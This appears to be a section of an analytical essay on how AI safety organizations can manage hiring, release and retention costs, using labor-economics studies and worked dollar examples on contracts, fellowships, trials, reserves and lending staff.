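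Most AI safety groups would get little from a scheme like Italy's. The average organization has nine or ten people, which is below the Italian scheme's size threshold. The subsidy was also capped at about €1,065 a month in 2009, a small part of a well-paid researcher's lost wages.

### Temporary contracts

A fixed-term contract lowers the release cost, F, because the employer can let it expire. For the researcher in the example, this saves little. If the organization needs a post for two years, the work has to bring in $5,000 a month above the wage to recover the hiring cost and another $833 a month to recover the release cost. A fixed-term contract removes at most the $833, so it lowers the hiring threshold from $20,833 a month to no less than $20,000.

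Temporary contracts may increase the cost of hiring per month of useful work, because employers train people less if they expect them to leave. *Restricting Temporary Contracts Increases Firm-Provided Training* (Adrjan, Jessen and Victoria Lanzón, 2026) examined 3.1 million Spanish job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. Only 5 percent of advertisements for temporary jobs offered training, compared with 14 percent of those for permanent jobs.

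That gap could reflect the kinds of jobs that are temporary. But in 2022 Spain abolished its most common type of temporary contract and restricted the others, which affected some occupations far more than others. In the third of occupations that had relied most on temporary contracts, the share of advertisements offering training rose by 4.3 percentage points relative to the third that had relied on them least. Adrjan and colleagues found an increase of 1.6 points when they compared occupations within the same firm, so hiring must have shifted toward firms that already offered training, and this shift accounted for much of the change. Advertisements also show what employers intend rather than what they do, and a labor force survey found a smaller increase in actual training.

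Temporary contracts make employment fall faster in a slump. In *Two-Tier Labor Markets in the Great Recession*, Bentolila, Cahuc and colleagues (2010) compared France and Spain, which both had about 8 percent unemployment before the crisis. By the end of 2009 the rate had reached 10 percent in France and 19 percent in Spain. About a third of Spanish employees had been on temporary contracts, roughly twice the French share. Spain lost 1.38 million temporary jobs and 1.33 million jobs overall, so permanent employment rose slightly.

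In Spain, permanent staff were much more expensive to dismiss than temporary staff, so employers tended to use successive temporary contracts instead of making people permanent. Using a model of the Spanish and French labor markets, Bentolila and colleagues estimate that Spain could have avoided about 45 percent of the increase in unemployment if it had adopted French employment law before the crisis. Spain's construction industry had also collapsed, which would have raised unemployment under any rules.

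An AI safety organization with both permanent and fixed-term contracts could have a similar problem. When money runs short, it will be tempted to let the fixed-term contracts expire, even if the people on them are the hardest to replace. Fixed-term contracts are safer when the person hired can already do the work or another organization has paid for the training.

### Fellowships as a pool of candidates

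A fellowship is also a temporary job, but one meant to provide training. It reduces the replacement cost, H, because the employer spends less on selection and the new person becomes productive sooner.

A fellowship can be an expensive way to recruit. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its four-month fellowship since early 2025, and that over 35 percent of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full time. Each fellow gets about $15,000 of computing power a month, or $60,000 in total. At a 35 percent hiring rate, that is about $171,000 of computing power per hire, before stipends and mentors' time. The program also has benefits besides hiring, as over 65 percent of fellows published work from it and many went on to safety jobs elsewhere.

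Small organizations benefit most, since they can hire people whom someone else has paid to train. Suppose a former fellow needs no further assessment and three fewer months of ramp-up. By the earlier estimates, this reduces H from $120,000 to $72,500. The break-even slump then shortens from 14 months to about nine, so the organization has less reason to keep surplus staff. New hiring also becomes worthwhile at a horizon of about nine months instead of 18.

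These savings depend on finding a suitable former fellow who is still looking for work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that organizations share a database of promising candidates they had to turn down, and let people who narrowly missed a place in one program go straight to interviews for another. Many applicants already agree to let employers share their details. The US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship went further, assessing graduates centrally and letting any federal agency hire those who passed. AI safety groups would first have to agree on a standard, which could be difficult because so many rely on the opinions of colleagues they know.

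### Work trials and mentors' evaluations

MATS Research's interviewees disagreed about how long employers need to observe a candidate. Some suggested four-week trials purely for assessment, which would let a program screen four or five times as many people but leave little time for research. Others wanted more than the usual three months.

A trial can be worthwhile for a single candidate because any new hire has to go through a first month anyway. In the earlier calculation, with one hire in five failing, the expected cost of filling a post was $119,000. Suppose the organization treats the first month as a trial, which costs about $20,000 in supervision and lost output, and ends the contract without a release cost if the person is unsuitable. The expected cost then falls to about $109,000 if the trial catches half of the bad hires, and to $100,000 if it catches all of them.

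Each extra candidate tried out for a post costs about $18,500 in pay and supervision, so testing five people instead of one adds $74,000. Trying out several people makes sense only if a program or funder pays, or if several employers can choose among the candidates. Trials also exclude people who cannot leave their current job for a month.

The right length for a trial period probably depends on the work. In four weeks, an employer can see whether someone writes sound code and gets on with colleagues, but it takes longer to find out whether they can choose a good research question and abandon a bad one without being told.

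MATS's interviewees also wanted each fellow to leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Two hours of a mentor's time would cost $400 at the rate used earlier, compared with the $10,000 allowed for selection. Mentors may praise everyone, as professors do, because they want their fellows to get jobs. Programs could discourage this by asking mentors to rank their fellows, and by checking a few years later whose high ratings proved accurate. Employers could write the same kind of evaluation for staff they release, which might shorten the job search and reduce the harm to the employer's reputation.

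### Placements in government

A placement gives a researcher the tacit knowledge that MATS's interviewees thought people could learn only on the job, which makes a later move into governance easier. If technical work loses value, the placement raises v because the researcher can do policy work well.

The Horizon Fellowship places people with technical and other expertise in US government offices and think tanks. Over 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time policy and government roles, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The program selects people who want such a career, so the figure does not show how a reluctant interpretability researcher would do. A placement can also show someone that they dislike government work, which is useful but costly to learn this way.

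Funding lasts one to two years, with a salary of $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year, according to a notice at Rutgers. If an AI safety organization paid for a year's placement itself, the researcher in the example would cost it $180,000 and do none of its work that year. Under the earlier assumptions about the value of governance work, the organization would recover this cost only if its horizon was longer than three years. An organization with short timelines should therefore hire people who have already had a placement.

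If the Horizon Institute for Public Service pays, the employer saves the salary but may not get the researcher back. A part-time program would be less disruptive. Horizon's job advertisement *Program Director (Career Accelerator)* describes a remote program of mentoring and training for people at any career stage, with grants of up to $100,000 each. The program had 45 participants in its second cohort and had approved 15 grants.

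Placements can also attract political suspicion. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It treated the program as a way for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has supported much AI safety work, to gain influence. Placing people with both parties offers some protection, but an official who believes such a report may be wary of anyone who has been through the program.

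### People who can do both technical and policy work

An organization can also prepare for a pivot by employing people who already have both technical and policy skills. If technical work loses value, they can spend more time on policy without a long ramp-up, so v falls less.

Employers seem to want such people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites unpublished data suggesting a high need for them, but warns that current information on governance hiring is scarce. A commenter on MATS's report describes demand for people who understand AI safety and can turn a general idea into something a government will carry out. These people need good judgment about organizations as well as technical knowledge.

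Keeping up two sets of skills takes time. Suppose a technical researcher spends one day a week on policy work and is half as productive at it as at research. If a month of research is worth $18,000, this costs $1,800 a month. If the policy work halves the $75,000 cost of a later move into technical governance, it saves money only if the organization expects to make that move within about 21 months. A group that changes direction every five years should let its researchers specialize. Even a group that changes more often probably needs only one or two people with both skills, who can help the others make the move.

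### Contractors

A contractor has almost no release cost but is usually paid more than an employee. If the difference is $5,000 a month, after four months it cancels out the $20,000 saved on release. A longer contract is worthwhile only if the contractor also needs less training. That may be true for editing reports or building a well-specified software tool, but it is less likely for research that depends on knowing what the team has already tried. AI agents now do much of the well-specified programming, which leaves fewer good uses for contractors.

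Former employees are an exception because they already know the work. An organization could lay off a researcher but pay them $1,500 a month for a tenth of their time, to answer questions and keep up with the project. Over a 12-month slump, this costs $18,000. Suppose it would cost $40,000 to bring them back up to speed, compared with $120,000 for a new person. The arrangement then pays for itself if it raises the chance that they return by about 23 percentage points, even if their advice in the meantime is worth nothing.

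### Cash reserves

Reserves let an organization follow the rule, though they do not change any of the costs in it. Giupponi and Landais found that short-time work raised the chance of surviving another year by about 17 percent among firms that entered the crisis with less cash than most. They found no significant effect on firms with more cash.

A nonprofit may need a larger reserve than the monthly loss alone would require, because a researcher's work can be valuable without bringing in money for their salary. If the grants for three researchers stop, the organization has to find $45,000 a month. Keeping them for 24 months, twice the expected length of the slump in the example, would cost $1.08 million, or just over seven months of payroll for a group of ten with similar salaries.

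Money held in reserve cannot pay for work now, and donors may prefer a group that spends what they give. Reserves can also make it easier to put off a difficult decision. MIRI's reserves let it take two years to look for a new strategy, but a less disciplined group with equal savings could spend those years paying for work it no longer believed in. If very capable AI arrives soon, much of the reserve may never be useful.

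### A small team in each kind of work

An organization can keep a few people on a team instead of moving everyone to whatever work looks most valuable. If demand for the team recovers, those who stayed can assess candidates and train new colleagues, which makes rebuilding the team cheaper.

Suppose an organization has five researchers like the one in the example. If German firms' hiring costs are a guide, replacing all five in one year would cost about eight times as much as replacing one, or $972,000. Replacing three would cost about $500,000. Keeping two people through a slump would save $472,000 in hiring costs and $40,000 in release costs, but lose $20,000 a month. Keeping them would therefore be worthwhile for a slump of up to nearly 26 months, compared with 14 months if each replacement cost the same. This estimate probably understates the benefit, because it leaves out the help the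 two would give in choosing and supervising the new people. But it also applies an average for German firms to a very small research group, and assumes that the organization would want to refill all five posts.

A group of ten people can't easily keep separate teams for technical, governance and communications work. Each team would have about three members, and losing one senior person could leave it unable to function. Small organizations may do better to specialize and rely on other organizations to maintain the remaining skills.

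### When another employer keeps the researcher

If another AI safety group hires a released researcher, the field loses little beyond what the researcher would have produced between jobs. Similarly, Brinkmann and colleagues found that when firms in Germany ran out of short-time support, more of their workers left, but nearly all of the additional leavers moved straight to other employers, even where unemployment was high.

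An organization can sometimes lend the researcher to another group during the slump and get the same benefit without losing them. If the borrower pays $12,000 of the $15,000 monthly cost, the lender pays only the remaining $3,000 and could afford to wait almost four years. The main risk is that the researcher will prefer working for the borrower.

If no employer has an opening, an independent grant can keep the researcher in the field, as members of MIRI's agent foundations team hoped when they left. Three months' support for the researcher in the example would cost $45,000, or $30,000 net if their work in that time is worth $5,000 a month. If replacing them would cost the field $120,000, the grant is worthwhile as long as it reduces the chance of their leaving by at least 25 percentage points.

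Funders would have to act quickly for this to work, since a grant that takes six months to arrive is no use to someone with three months of savings. They would also have to fund research that an organization has just decided to stop, so they would need to judge its value themselves. This is a lot to ask of the world's AI safety grantmakers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that there are only a few dozen of them and describes their capacity as insufficient for the field's present needs.

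Funders and employers read the same papers and talk to the same people. If they all lose confidence in a line of research at once, its researchers cannot simply move to a similar job, and the field may lose a skill that no organization meant to eliminate.

Some people will leave for unrelated jobs. MATS reports that 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that less prestigious programs may do worse. The MATS figure describes people entering the field, and nobody seems to have tracked how many stay after an employer lets them go. A programmer with a family and rent to pay may take a software job within weeks and never come back. Others may go to AI companies to make models more capable, which people who worry about the pace of AI progress might consider worse than losing them to unrelated work.

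### The case against keeping people

Many of these arrangements help organizations keep people, which is not always good for the field. An employer considers the cost of replacing a researcher but has little reason to consider what they could do elsewhere. Suppose the researcher in the example, whose work is now worth $5,000 a month, could do work worth $18,000 a month at another group. Over a 12-month slump, the field would gain $156,000 from the move, more than the $140,000 cost of releasing and replacing them. Time spent settling in would reduce the gain, but the other group would also avoid training someone from scratch. The original employer would still save $20,000 by keeping the researcher.

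Italy's experience suggests that this drawback can be substantial. In areas where more workers were on short-time work, firms outside the scheme hired fewer people and grew more slowly, and productivity growth was lower. Giupponi and Landais estimate that without the scheme, Italian unemployment would have been almost 2 percentage points higher during the recession, but productivity would have been about 2 percent higher. In AI safety, most technical researchers can find some kind of job, so unemployment matters less than whether they can find one where they are more useful.

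Surplus staff also take up senior people's time. A researcher on a project that nobody expects to succeed still needs a senior colleague to read drafts and discuss results, and that colleague could be training a newcomer instead. With so many fellows looking for posts, an organization that keeps a junior researcher it doesn't need may be turning away someone with more suitable skills.

This objection is much weaker for senior researchers, because a new fellow can't replace them and they can supervise several other people if the work recovers. It is also weaker if the only alternative is a job outside the field. An organization that decides to keep someone can limit the cost by setting a date to review the decision and writing down what would have to happen by then. The researcher should also know the date, so they can look for other work before then.
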